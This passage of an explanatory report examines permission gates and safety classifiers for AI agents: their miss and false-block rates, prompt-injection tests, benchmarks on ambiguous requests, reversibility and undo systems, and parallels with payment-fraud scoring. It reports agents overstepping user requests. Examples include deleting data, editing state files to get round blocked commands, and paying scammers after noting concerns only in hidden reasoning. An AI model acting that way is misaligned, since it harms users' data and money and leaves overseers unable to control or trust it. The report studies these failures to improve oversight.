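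Trębacz and colleagues measured misses with synthetic cases. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the overeager actions, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of the actions caused by certain prompt injections, such as leaking secrets or running an attacker's code. When the researchers added destructive deletions and data tampering, the combined rate dropped to 90.2%, so the rate for the added categories must have been below that. They explain that the reviewer allowed these cases mostly because it rated the harm as not serious enough to deny, and that they often agreed with it. They give no sample sizes, so readers can't tell how precise these rates are.

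Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested Codex with and without Auto-review by running 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, about 137 of the 720 attacks succeeded when Codex had full access and 42 succeeded when Auto-review was on, a 69% reduction. OpenAI has since released a newer version. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no gate, so nearly all of that resistance came from the models themselves.

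### A test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests whose aim is clear but whose exact target is not. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts covering four maintenance tasks: deleting old code branches, canceling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts vary in how specific the request is, how many items it could cover, and whether those items belong to a low-impact or high-impact system. In one of the vaguest, the user remarks that a stale job for a certain ticket "could use attention". An answer key lists the items each request covers.

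The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Another Claude model compared each action with the answer key, and a human checker agreed with its verdict in 44 of 50 sampled cases.

| Actions | Unauthorized | Missed | Authorized | Blocked by mistake |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
| Checked by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
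| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 (0%) |

The classifier did no better than chance on the actions it checked, blocking 30% of the unauthorized ones and 32% of the authorized ones. This is partly because the agent often retried a restart after auto mode blocked it, and each attempt counted separately. Restarts account for 13 of the 22 false blocks.

The other 93 actions, or 36.8% of the total, never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited the file that recorded the system's state instead. Exempting project edits from review is reasonable for source code, which users can check through version control, but much less so for a file that controls a running system.

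The classifier was stricter on high-impact systems than on low-impact ones, but not more accurate. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while its false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. It also missed 77.6% of unauthorized actions when the request could cover many items, compared with 94.4% when the request named a single one. Ji and colleagues caution that the mix of tasks explains part of this difference.

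### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

A miss rate is an average over the harmful actions in a particular test, and these two tests contain very different ones. The 81% includes actions that the classifier never checked. If a share *u* of harmful actions skips the classifier and it misses a share *m* of the rest, the overall miss rate is

*u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*.

In AmPermBench, *u* is 36% and *m* is 70%, which gives 81%. The rate to compare with 17% is therefore 70%.

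Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how hard the cases are. The 52 overeager actions arose in real work, and many went well past what the user had asked for. AmPermBench places permitted and forbidden targets side by side. For example, one prompt covers the job "job-dev-4812-a" but not "job-dev-4812-s". The agent can look up which job is which, but the classifier doesn't see what it finds. AmPermBench also counts any action on the wrong item as unsafe, even if the harm would be small. Ji and colleagues describe their test as a deliberate stress test and warn against using its rates to predict auto mode's performance in ordinary use.

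An operator's miss rate depends on the mix of harmful actions that reach the classifier. If 10% of them resemble AmPermBench's and the rest resemble the 52 real ones, the classifier would miss about 22%. If half resemble AmPermBench's, it would miss about 44%. An agent that manages shared servers probably faces more of these hard AmPermBench-like cases than one that works on a single programmer's code.

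### What a block means in ordinary use

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100,000 actions that reach a gate are dangerous. At auto mode's published error rates, the gate would block 0.4% of safe actions and miss 17% of dangerous ones. That is about 400 false blocks, 8 dangerous actions caught and 2 missed, so only about 2% of its blocks would be correct.

| Dangerous actions per 100,000 | Caught | Missed | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
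|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 400 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 400 | 2% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |

This happens even though the gate is about 208 times as likely to block a dangerous action as a harmless one (83% divided by 0.4%). In AmPermBench, by contrast, the classifier couldn't tell authorized actions from unauthorized ones, yet 27 of its 49 blocks (55%) were correct. More than half of the actions it checked were unauthorized, so blocking at random would have been correct just as often.

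It is hard to know which row of the table applies. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overstep when no gate is active. They ran four agent products about 7,500 times on 500 harmless requests that each offered some way to go too far, such as a cleanup job in a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. Agents overstepped in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products. The rate per ordinary action must be far lower, since the tasks were built to offer ways to overstep and each run involved many actions. But the range is so wide that one operator can't safely use another's base rate.

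In the same example, auto mode's first stage alone would make about 8,500 false blocks and miss 0.7 dangerous actions, compared with 400 and 1.7 for both stages together. The second stage therefore avoids about 8,100 false blocks but lets through one more dangerous action. If a false block costs $2, this is worthwhile only if the missed action costs less than about $16,000 on average. If the agent recovers by itself and a false block costs 10 cents, the limit is about $800. An operator might therefore prefer the first stage's verdict for the few commands that can destroy production data, but that rate of blocking would be too disruptive for most routine work.

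A more cautious second stage keeps more of the first stage's catches but removes fewer false alarms. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a reasoning model rechecks calls that an automatic audit has flagged. This reduced the share of harmless calls flagged from 26.5% to 17.5%, while the share of attacks that succeeded stayed at 4.1%. The recheck removed about a third of the false alarms, whereas auto mode's second stage removes about 95%. The test had 76 tasks, too few to rule out a small increase in successful attacks.

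### Misreading what the user authorized

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treats this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, it treats one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later. The developers tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix worth the side effects.

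Models do much better when someone writes the permission down. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 scenarios, each with one action in four contexts, two that permit it and two that forbid it. For example, a refund is allowed while an employee's authority is active but not after a manager withdraws it. Of eight guards tested on 160 cases, two judged every case correctly. Three others allowed between 6 and 17 of the 80 forbidden actions and refused between 8 and 15 of the 80 permitted ones. A guard built to detect harmful content rather than missing permission allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions.

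Written limits also help the agent itself. In paired runs by Qu and colleagues, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when only that statement was removed. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from inferring permission that the user never spelled out, which AmPermBench also tests. An operator can reduce this difficulty by having users name the items an agent may change.

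Adding a second reviewer is a more expensive remedy. Jing and colleagues also tested guards on 1,215 access requests with formal rules, 767 of them permitted. The best guard, the language model Qwen3.5-27B, made one wrong approval and ten wrong refusals. Requiring a second guard's agreement removed the wrong approval but refused another 171 permitted requests. More than a third of the test requests were forbidden, but if only 10 in 100,000 were, the same error rates would mean about a million extra wrong refusals for each wrong approval prevented. At $2 each, those refusals would cost about $2 million, which would not be worthwhile even to prevent a $1 million loss. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single wrong approval.

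A broken gate can also get a perfect score on a test that counts only the harmful actions it lets through. In another experiment, Jing and colleagues asked a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, for a structured review. The software couldn't read the format of most of its answers, and the system blocks an action when that happens. In one run no forbidden action got through, but 58 of the 80 blocks were formatting failures, and only 10 of the 80 permitted actions ran.

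Misread permission isn't the main cause of error in every test. *StepGuard* (2026) sorts 575 guard errors by cause. Among the 268 misses, authorization or privacy errors, misunderstood tools, and risks that build up over several steps each account for 17.5%. Missed malicious intent is slightly more common, at 19.8%. In the largest group of the 307 false alarms (25.7%), the agent met something suspicious and handled it safely. Misread permission probably matters most when the user is honest and the agent is overeager, as in the real misses above.

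Guards that look for the influence of outside text can also flag authorized actions, because a webpage may suggest something the user has also authorized. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) found that adjusting the threshold only partly fixed this, because settings that caught more unauthorized actions also flagged more harmless authorized ones.

### Errors that come from missing facts

A reviewer can know exactly what the user has permitted and still not know what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean`, which runs whatever cleanup steps the project's makefile defines. It deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

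The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks of this sort and paired each with a harmless task that had the same request and command. They ran auto mode with other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, so the results reflect auto mode's design more than the accuracy of Anthropic's classifier. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode, compared with 71.6% when the agent ran without approval in different software. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the harmless tasks. On SABER, a broader set of 682 programming tasks, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% without approval.

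A stricter reviewer that Wu and colleagues designed reduced harm to 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, but it also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When they ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and showed the same reviewer what had changed, harm fell to 7.8% and false blocks to 1.0%. Most of the reviewer's earlier errors therefore came from missing information, not poor judgment.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) reports a similar weakness in guards for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. The best guard, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, classified 79.9% of 324 actions correctly. It was right about all 49 actions from ordinary tasks, but only half of the 58 actions from tasks in which the researchers had added a hazard to the computer's files or settings. In one such task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the browser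 also holds other history that the agent should keep. Over 45 complete tasks, the guard reduced the number that ended unsafely from 17 to 15, but it also stopped one task that the agent would have completed safely. The guards tested were models from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Error rates can also change sharply when a gate is used on different work. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) set their guard's thresholds using safe sessions from one benchmark. On new sessions from the same benchmark, the guard raised false alarms in 3.7% of the safe ones, which is consistent with one alarm in 27 sessions. With the same thresholds, the rate was 9.8%, 13.6% and 29.4% on three other benchmarks. Catch rates varied even more for some of the six guards they compared it with. One, TRACES, caught 96.3% of the unsafe sessions in one benchmark and 16.2% in another. An operator with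 a fixed limit on false alarms therefore has to set the threshold using its own agents' actions, and check it again when their work changes.

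## Severity and reversibility: what an agent's action does not state

A card purchase has an amount that limits the possible loss, but an agent's action usually comes with no such figure. A gate therefore has to estimate what the action could destroy or reveal, and whether anyone could undo it.

### Three separate quantities

Severity is how bad the harm is. Blast radius is how much an action can affect if it goes wrong. Reversibility is whether someone can restore the earlier state, and at what cost. Any one of them can be a problem when the other two are not, as in these invented examples:

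| Mistaken action | Severity | Blast radius | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a shop's only order server during a sale | High | One server | Yes, by restarting it |
| Changing the indentation of 50,000 files under version control | Low | 50,000 files | Yes, with one command |
| Emailing a colleague the wrong room for a meeting | Low | One reader | No, only send a correction |

The shop gets its server back but not the sales it lost, so an action can be easy to reverse and still expensive. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, keep reversibility apart from severity for this reason. They sort agents' actions into five classes:

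- R0: the action has no effect.
- R1: the agent or its user can restore the earlier state exactly.
- R2: a further action can compensate at a known, limited cost.
- R3: recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort.
- R4: the action is irreversible.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible if compensation exists but costs too much. By that definition, a mistake that a large company can afford to compensate for could be irreversible for a small one.

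Anthropic combined all three quantities in the scale it used to grade the flagged Claude Code sessions described earlier. A 0 is a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is damage to a production system, such as deleting rows from its database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all of its source code. A single number makes sessions easy to rank, but an operator can't tell from a 7 whether the deleted rows are in a backup. Anthropic's model also graded the sessions after they happened, but a gate has to estimate the harm before the action runs.

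### One command, different outcomes

The command `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes. It does nothing if there are none, but it can also destroy the only copy of a day's work. `git push` sends code to a shared repository, which is routine if the repository is private but leaks the code if it is public. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes an agent that tried to delete a file named `~` but didn't escape the character, so the command deleted the user's home directory.

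Reversibility can depend on details that have little to do with the command. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs that contained unsaved drafts. Drafts in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and drafts in a rich-text editor didn't come back in any of the three.

### How many actions look irreversible

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a company whose agents take 20,000 actions a day would have about 160 that appear irreversible. A person who spent 33 seconds on each, as reviewers did with the best interface in the earlier experiment, could check them all in about an hour and a half.

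The 0.8% figure is rough because Claude judged each call from its immediate context and couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, which involves many file edits that are easy to reverse. A company whose agents mostly write to customers would have a far higher share.

Permanent damage is much more common among actions that have already gone wrong. Among the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* with a known outcome, 23% involved total data loss and 17% partial loss. In another 29%, the damage took substantial effort to repair, and in 31% it was easy to reverse. People may be more likely to report permanent losses, so their true share is probably lower than the combined 40%.

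### Estimating the harm in advance

The simplest method is to assign a risk to each type of tool. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools, lets developers supply four hints about a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes can destroy anything, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it interacts with the outside world. A missing hint defaults to the riskier answer. But a careless or malicious developer could label a deletion tool as read-only, so Model Context Protocol (2026) tells client software to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

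The hints also cannot describe an action that is only partly reversible. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints for 481 tools into their five classes, the results differed from their own draft labels for 118 tools (24.5%). Their labels are uncertain too. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 tools with an AI's help, the new ratings matched the draft for only 75 and were stricter for 67. The disagreement was partly over assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see a change before someone reversed it.

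More detailed rules can use the command's text. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a gate with 170 rules that also decodes disguised commands and suggests safer ones. On 300 test scenarios, it reached the right verdict in 95.0% but the right risk level in only 73.7%. A gate can therefore be good at deciding what to block but not at estimating how much harm it prevented.

The gate can also look up facts the command leaves out, as auto mode does when it checks for unsaved work or a repository's visibility. *LEANGUARD* (2026) applies this idea to agents that handle orders and refunds. Whether a refund is permitted may depend on earlier actions or on whether someone has already attempted it, so the gate checks trusted records before applying its rules. These checks are precise, but someone has to think of each one in advance, and the facts can change between the check and the action.

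A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. For example, `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would delete, and a database can count the rows that match a deletion's conditions. A rule in *AgentGuard* (2026) requires the agent to preview the exact targets before changing files and to reject unexpectedly broad effects. The preview has to be thorough, since in the Windows case a list of the folders in the old copy would have looked safe unless the preview also followed the links to live files.

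### POLAR: searching for an inverse action

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that tries to work out how to undo an action before allowing it. For each tool that changes data, a person records in advance what would reverse its effects. When the agent proposes an action, the gate uses these records and the current state of the system to assemble a sequence of undo steps. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1, where *w* is the person's confidence in the record:

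| How the action can be reversed | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it fully | *w* |
| Reversal works only under a certain condition | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates at a loss, such as a cancellation fee | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| Nothing reverses it, or it affects the outside world | 0 |

The score of the whole sequence is the score of its weakest step:

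*φ* = min(*φ*₁, *φ*₂, …, *φₙ*).

If *w* is 0.95 and the loss is 0.10, a compensating step scores 0.855. The gate blocks an action if it can't find a complete sequence of undo steps or if the sequence scores below 0.80. It never runs these steps, so a high score doesn't prove that they would work.

Kang and colleagues tested six models as customer-service agents in simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. These are the changes in average task reward when they added the gate:

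| Agent model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Nemotron 9B | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120B | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

With the gate, reward on airline tasks rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models, but it improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. The two models that did best on airline tasks without the gate did worse with it. In retail, the gate mostly refused returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers often have good reason to request. It scored these actions at zero because they affect the outside world.

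Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search for an inverse. In separate runs with Qwen3 8B, Kang and colleagues limited the gate to full reversals. The airline had none on record, so the gate refused almost every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the complete version. Weak agents may make so many wrong changes that refusing nearly all changes helps. The reward also measures whether the agent did its task correctly, not how much harm the gate prevented.

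Waghmare and Sufi found a similar drawback when they applied their classes to recorded sessions with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their policy requires approval for anything in classes R2 to R4, and it treats outgoing actions as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. It would have paused all 29 of the successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action, but also 1,904 of the 8,761 calls (22%) in harmless sessions. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls in Anthropic's test, although the two sets of actions are very different. If an action is irreversible, a mistake would be permanent, but a gate still needs other evidence that the action is a mistake.

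### Removing the irreversible step

Some engineers would rather make actions reversible than predict which ones are harmful. If an operator can restore any deleted database, the gate doesn't need to detect whether a deletion was intended. The operator also doesn't need to estimate the tiny probability of a mistake.

After the PocketOS deletion, for example, Railway extended its deletion grace period to its API, as announced in its *Changelog #0288* (2026). Abdelwahab describes the general principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". But in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, an anonymous Railway user complains that a deleted volume still counted toward the account's storage limit during the grace period, which prevented the user from setting up a replacement.

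Backups provide similar protection if the agent can't delete them too. Ransomware operators often try to destroy a victim's backups, and an agent with an administrator's credentials could do the same by mistake. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* suggests that a backup service refuse all deletion requests from customer accounts and require approval through a separate channel for exceptions. If the service delays deletions instead, it also has to send an alert that will reach the owner. The document recommends keeping backups for a fixed period rather than keeping a fixed number, because a rapid series of corrupted backups could otherwise replace the good ones.

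An operator can also limit what the agent can reach or how much one action can change. Claude once tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on a shared cluster) inside Anthropic. Auto mode flagged the command, but a fixed limit of, say, ten pods per command would have stopped it without any judgment about what the user wanted. Such limits also make the cost rule's threshold less extreme, as explained earlier.

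The best evidence for this approach comes from YoloFS. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* introduces this file system, which holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them and shows the agent what each command changed. The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. The damage went ahead in ten tasks without YoloFS, while with it Claude noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, Claude accepted the changes as normal, but they remained in the staging area, where a user could still reject them.

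Claude Code also asked for permission less often with YoloFS. It averaged 0.4 requests per task across 112 routine tasks, compared with 0.9 without YoloFS, and completed about 99% of the tasks either way. However, the projects with hidden damage had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and no real users reviewed the changes. Someone who has to accept thousands of changes at the end of a long session may well miss a bad one.

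### When undoing fails

Waghmare and Sufi list three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user must be able to restore it without another person's help, and outsiders must not have seen or acted on the changed state.

Even then, an undo can destroy other people's work. In one of their tests, an agent edited one paragraph of a file, and a later edit changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit every time. A method that compared the original, the agent's version and the current file removed only the agent's edit. When both edits changed the same line, this method left the file unchanged for someone to resolve. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that had since been added to it.

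An undo system can also run out of space. *enclawed* (2026) describes one that records how to reverse each action as the action runs, but keeps these records in limited memory. When the memory is full, the system discards records and can no longer undo the corresponding actions. Many agent systems can't undo anything. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and methods for reversing effects outside the agent in even fewer.

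### Messages, disclosures and payments

The main objection to relying on undo is that some actions can't be reversed. Restoring a backup doesn't make a leaked password secret again, and deleting a message doesn't help once someone has read it. YoloFS therefore also includes a gate that asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that takes a snapshot before each destructive action. Snapshots can't reverse effects outside the system, and the paper recommends human approval when those effects are irreversible. Permission limits also have gaps, and Yang points out that a sandboxed agent could leak a customer database through a web connection it is allowed to use.

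Harms that an undo system cannot reverse are a substantial minority even among problems with files. In the public reports where the kind of harm was known, 44% involved overwriting, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets. A perfect undo system could have addressed at most 83% of them. Messages and payments would add to the harms that cannot be undone, but a study of file access largely leaves them out.

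An operator can delay some of these actions, for example by holding each email in a queue for ten minutes, which gives a slower model or a person time to decide whether to cancel. For payments that a refund can largely reverse, Waghmare and Sufi suggest approving a budget in advance, so that the agent needs to ask for approval only after spending it.

Undo can also make the gate's job easier by leaving it fewer actions to check. Suppose that out of 100,000 actions, 10 are dangerous, 800 are irreversible, and 5 are both. At auto mode's published error rates, if the gate checked all 100,000, about 2% of its blocks would be correct. If it checked only the 800 irreversible actions, it would catch about 4 dangerous ones and wrongly block about 3 harmless ones, so more than half of its blocks would be correct. However, the error rates might be worse for irreversible actions, because an email that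 leaks a secret can look much like any other email.

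## Which lessons from payments carry over to agents

The case for scoring agents' actions the way card purchases are scored rests on seven premises about payments. There are many comparable events, and their outcomes are later recorded as labels. Each loss has a limit, its size is known in advance, and a known party bears it. The party being scored doesn't write the evidence used to score it, and a wrongful block does little harm.

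A purchase by an agent is a good test of the analogy because only the buyer changes. A database deletion changes the action too.

| Premise | An agent buys something | An agent deletes a database |
|---|---|---|
| Many comparable events | Few so far | Many deletions, few catastrophes |
| Outcomes come back as labels | Yes, but the cause of a dispute is less clear | Too few catastrophes to learn from |
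| Each loss has a limit | Yes | Only if the operator sets one |
| The size of the loss is visible | Yes | No |
| A known party bears the loss | Partly | Usually the operator, by default |
| The scored party doesn't write the evidence | Mostly | No, the agent writes the command |
| A wrongful block is cheap | Usually | Usually |

### When only the buyer changes

An agent's purchase still has an amount, the issuer can still decline it, and the customer can still dispute it. But a fraud model that learned from human shoppers may misjudge an honest agent. Forestell (2025), Visa's product chief, writes in *From bot to buyer* that merchants have spent decades tuning their systems to detect behavior that doesn't look human, and that agents often trigger them. In the invented fraud model from earlier, each other card tried on the same device that day adds 0.6 points to the total. If Marta's agent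 ran on a server that was also used to shop for 20 other customers that day, her ordinary purchase would gain 12 points, and the model's estimate of the probability of fraud would rise from 0.09% to 99%.

The payment networks are responding by making agents identifiable. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes a separate identifier for purchases that agents initiate, so that banks can apply different risk rules to them. It also describes payment tokens that only one authorized agent can use. Visa (2025) also introduced a protocol that helps merchants distinguish verified agents from malicious bots.

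Both networks added to these tools in September 2026. On September 9 Mastercard (2026) announced Agent Connect, which helps merchants sell through agents. The next day, Ant International (2026) said it was working with Visa and Mastercard on a shared "Know-Your-Agent" framework. The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks* reports that the framework would link each agent to a validated operator, but each network would keep its own process for deciding on purchases. On September 30 Mastercard added "trust and intelligence services" to Agent Pay, its program for agents' purchases, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Deploys New Risk Insights to Support Agentic Payments* (2026). Visa (2026) released a combined fraud score that banks can use before money leaves in a transfer between bank accounts, which is harder to reverse than a card payment.

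These scores still have little history behind them. Visa had 5.2 billion cards and other payment credentials in October 2026 but only about 50 AI partners in production, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). Visa expected the number of partners to double within months. Until banks have seen many purchases by agents, they will have little basis for judging what is normal for an agent.

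### An honest buyer and a dishonest seller

Much card fraud detection looks for signs that someone other than the cardholder is using the card. When an agent pays, it is authorized to use the credential, so those signs are absent even if the purchase goes badly. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, give the example of a genuine seller that delivers a real service but charges 30% more than its listed price, which no identity check would detect.

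The researchers, from the company Gordon AI, generated artificial payment sessions based on 1,068 real payments and the prices of 1,647 services. They added 20 kinds of fraud, including six in which the seller is who it claims to be. They set their detectors' thresholds using only honest sessions, allowing up to 10% of them to be sent to review. On new honest sessions, the detectors flagged 6.5%.

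| Type of session | Share flagged |
|---|---:|
| Claimed identity differs from the authenticated one | 100% |
| Payment far above the agent's usual spending | 90% |
| Large payment split to stay under a limit | 53% |
| Seller adds charges in stages | 43% |
| Honest | 6.5% |
| Someone substitutes a different payee | 6% |
| Genuine seller overcharges by 15–70% | 3% |

The detectors flagged eight of the 20 kinds of fraud no more often than honest sessions. The rate for each kind has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so small differences between kinds mean little, but overcharging is clearly hard to detect. About 15% of honest purchases also cost more than 1.15 times the quoted price, so the detectors had to tolerate prices up to 1.45 times the quote to stay within the budget.

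A better record of what was agreed would help more than a better risk-score threshold. If a seller has to commit to a total at checkout, the agent's payment system can compare the charge with that total before paying. Similarly, a gate could compare a deletion with a list of targets the user approved.

The test also shows that an operator who combines several checks in one gate has to apply the budget to the final decision, not to each check separately. Seven detectors that each used the full 10% budget would together have sent 47% of sessions to review.

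Human review was unaffordable because the median payment was $0.007 and a $1 review cost 143 times as much. Srivastava and Paul put the break-even point at a median payment of about five cents. Below that, they suggest having people review an agent once enough suspicion has built up against it, instead of reviewing individual payments. Such small payments may become common, since Mastercard (2026) launched a service in June for agents that buy from one another in rapid chains of transactions. For a command that could destroy a database, a $1 review is cheap, and the limit is how many commands people can review carefully.

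These payments were also irreversible, unlike card payments. A chargeback would help a customer whom a seller had overcharged, but it would also let a dishonest customer keep the goods and get a refund by claiming that the agent had bought them without permission. Srivastava and Paul expect this to become the main kind of fraud wherever chargebacks exist, although they have no data on it.

It would also make the labels less reliable. A dispute over an agent's purchase could mean that a thief used the agent, the agent misunderstood, the seller cheated, or the customer changed their mind. If all four are labeled "fraud", a model trained on them will learn the wrong lesson from three. In 2025 Mastercard announced work on a way to verify that the shopper had approved details such as the amount, merchant and product. Visa's *AI agents and security* recommends permanent records of what triggered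 each payment, both to settle disputes and to correct the agent. A gate for other actions needs the same kind of record if its operator wants to learn afterward whether the agent or the instruction was at fault.

### Agents that suspect a scam and pay anyway

Fake sellers can also cheat agents. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and 53 legitimate ones so that agents could use them without risking real money. Each scam site showed a warning sign before the final step. On one, a renter had to send a private individual a deposit that, according to the site, wouldn't count toward the rent.

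The researchers gave six models ordinary tasks on these sites, such as booking a rental. Depending on the model, agents completed the scam in 11% to 35% of attempts. They went ahead with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

Many of the agents that paid had noticed a problem. After raising a concern, agents still paid in 328 of 1,433 payment episodes (23%), but they went ahead in only 3 of 360 episodes involving sensitive information. They most often cited the user's request as their reason. Some treated a spending limit as permission to pay any unexpected fee below it. Auto mode's classifier makes a similar mistake when it detects a danger but wrongly concludes that the user authorized the action.

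When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the same models identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them. A gate could put that question to a model before every payment. However, the six models also called an average of about 4% of the legitimate sites scams. If one shop in 1,000 were a scam, the gate would stop about 43 honest purchases for every scam it caught. That is too many honest purchases to refuse outright, but it might be acceptable for a step-up check. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that shoppers still want to make the final click themselves, so some may welcome the check.

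A simpler remedy was to add one sentence to the user's request, warning that some sites may be scams. In tests on three of the models, this warning cut the completion rate by 24 percentage points for scams and 3 points for legitimate tasks. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

The agents' doubts would also be useful evidence for a gate, but in 164 of 220 cases where a deceived agent had a specific concern, the concern appeared in its reasoning and not in its messages. Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive the agent's messages, since they could mislead it. An operator could instead let an agent's doubts raise the risk score without letting its reassurances lower it.

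These results may not apply to every agent. Most of the six were lighter models rather than their developers' strongest, and the researchers had to add the warning sign themselves on about half of the scam sites. They also didn't test how often people would have paid.

### Why some banks block all outside agents

On October 27, 2026, Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), Canada's largest bank, told staff that it would block other companies' AI agents, including Meta's Muse, from online banking. The main reasons given in an internal memo were that agents might do things the customer didn't expect and might expose RBC to legal liability, according to 凤凰网's *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg's. BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) reports that RBC acknowledged the decision would disappoint a small share of its clients,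 and that BMO confirmed it doesn't allow agents either. Within a week, MobileSyrup's *Canadian banks blocking AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) also listed CIBC and TD as blocking agents.

The US brokerage Charles Schwab blocks agents that log in as its clients (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). According to the Chinese financial news site JRJ, Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that neither the firm nor the client controls an outside agent, so nobody knows who is responsible if it makes a mistake. Schwab lets outside models look up balances and research through a separate connection, but they can't use it to move money.

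Blocking all agents can make sense under the cost rule even if nearly all of them are harmless. A bank earns little from letting an agent log in, so *C* is small, and it may have to pay for a bad transfer, so *L* is large and uncertain. Schwab's approach restricts clients less because it removes the ability to cause the loss and keeps the harmless uses.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Law and network rules decide in advance who bears most card fraud losses. US law has limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50 since 1970. Network rules divide the rest between the issuer and the merchant's side, depending partly on who authenticated the customer. These rules can also push one side to invest in better controls. Since October 2015, US merchants without chip terminals have generally been liable for purchases made with counterfeit copies of chip cards, which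 gave them a strong reason to buy the terminals.

These rules also give issuers a financial reason to tune the threshold, because the issuer both sets it and bears much of the loss. If an issuer loses €20 million a year to fraud and a better threshold would cut that by 5%, it can justify spending up to €1 million a year to find one.

If the party that sets the threshold bears only a share *s* of the loss, the threshold that minimizes its own costs is

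*p* > *C* / (*C* + *sL*).

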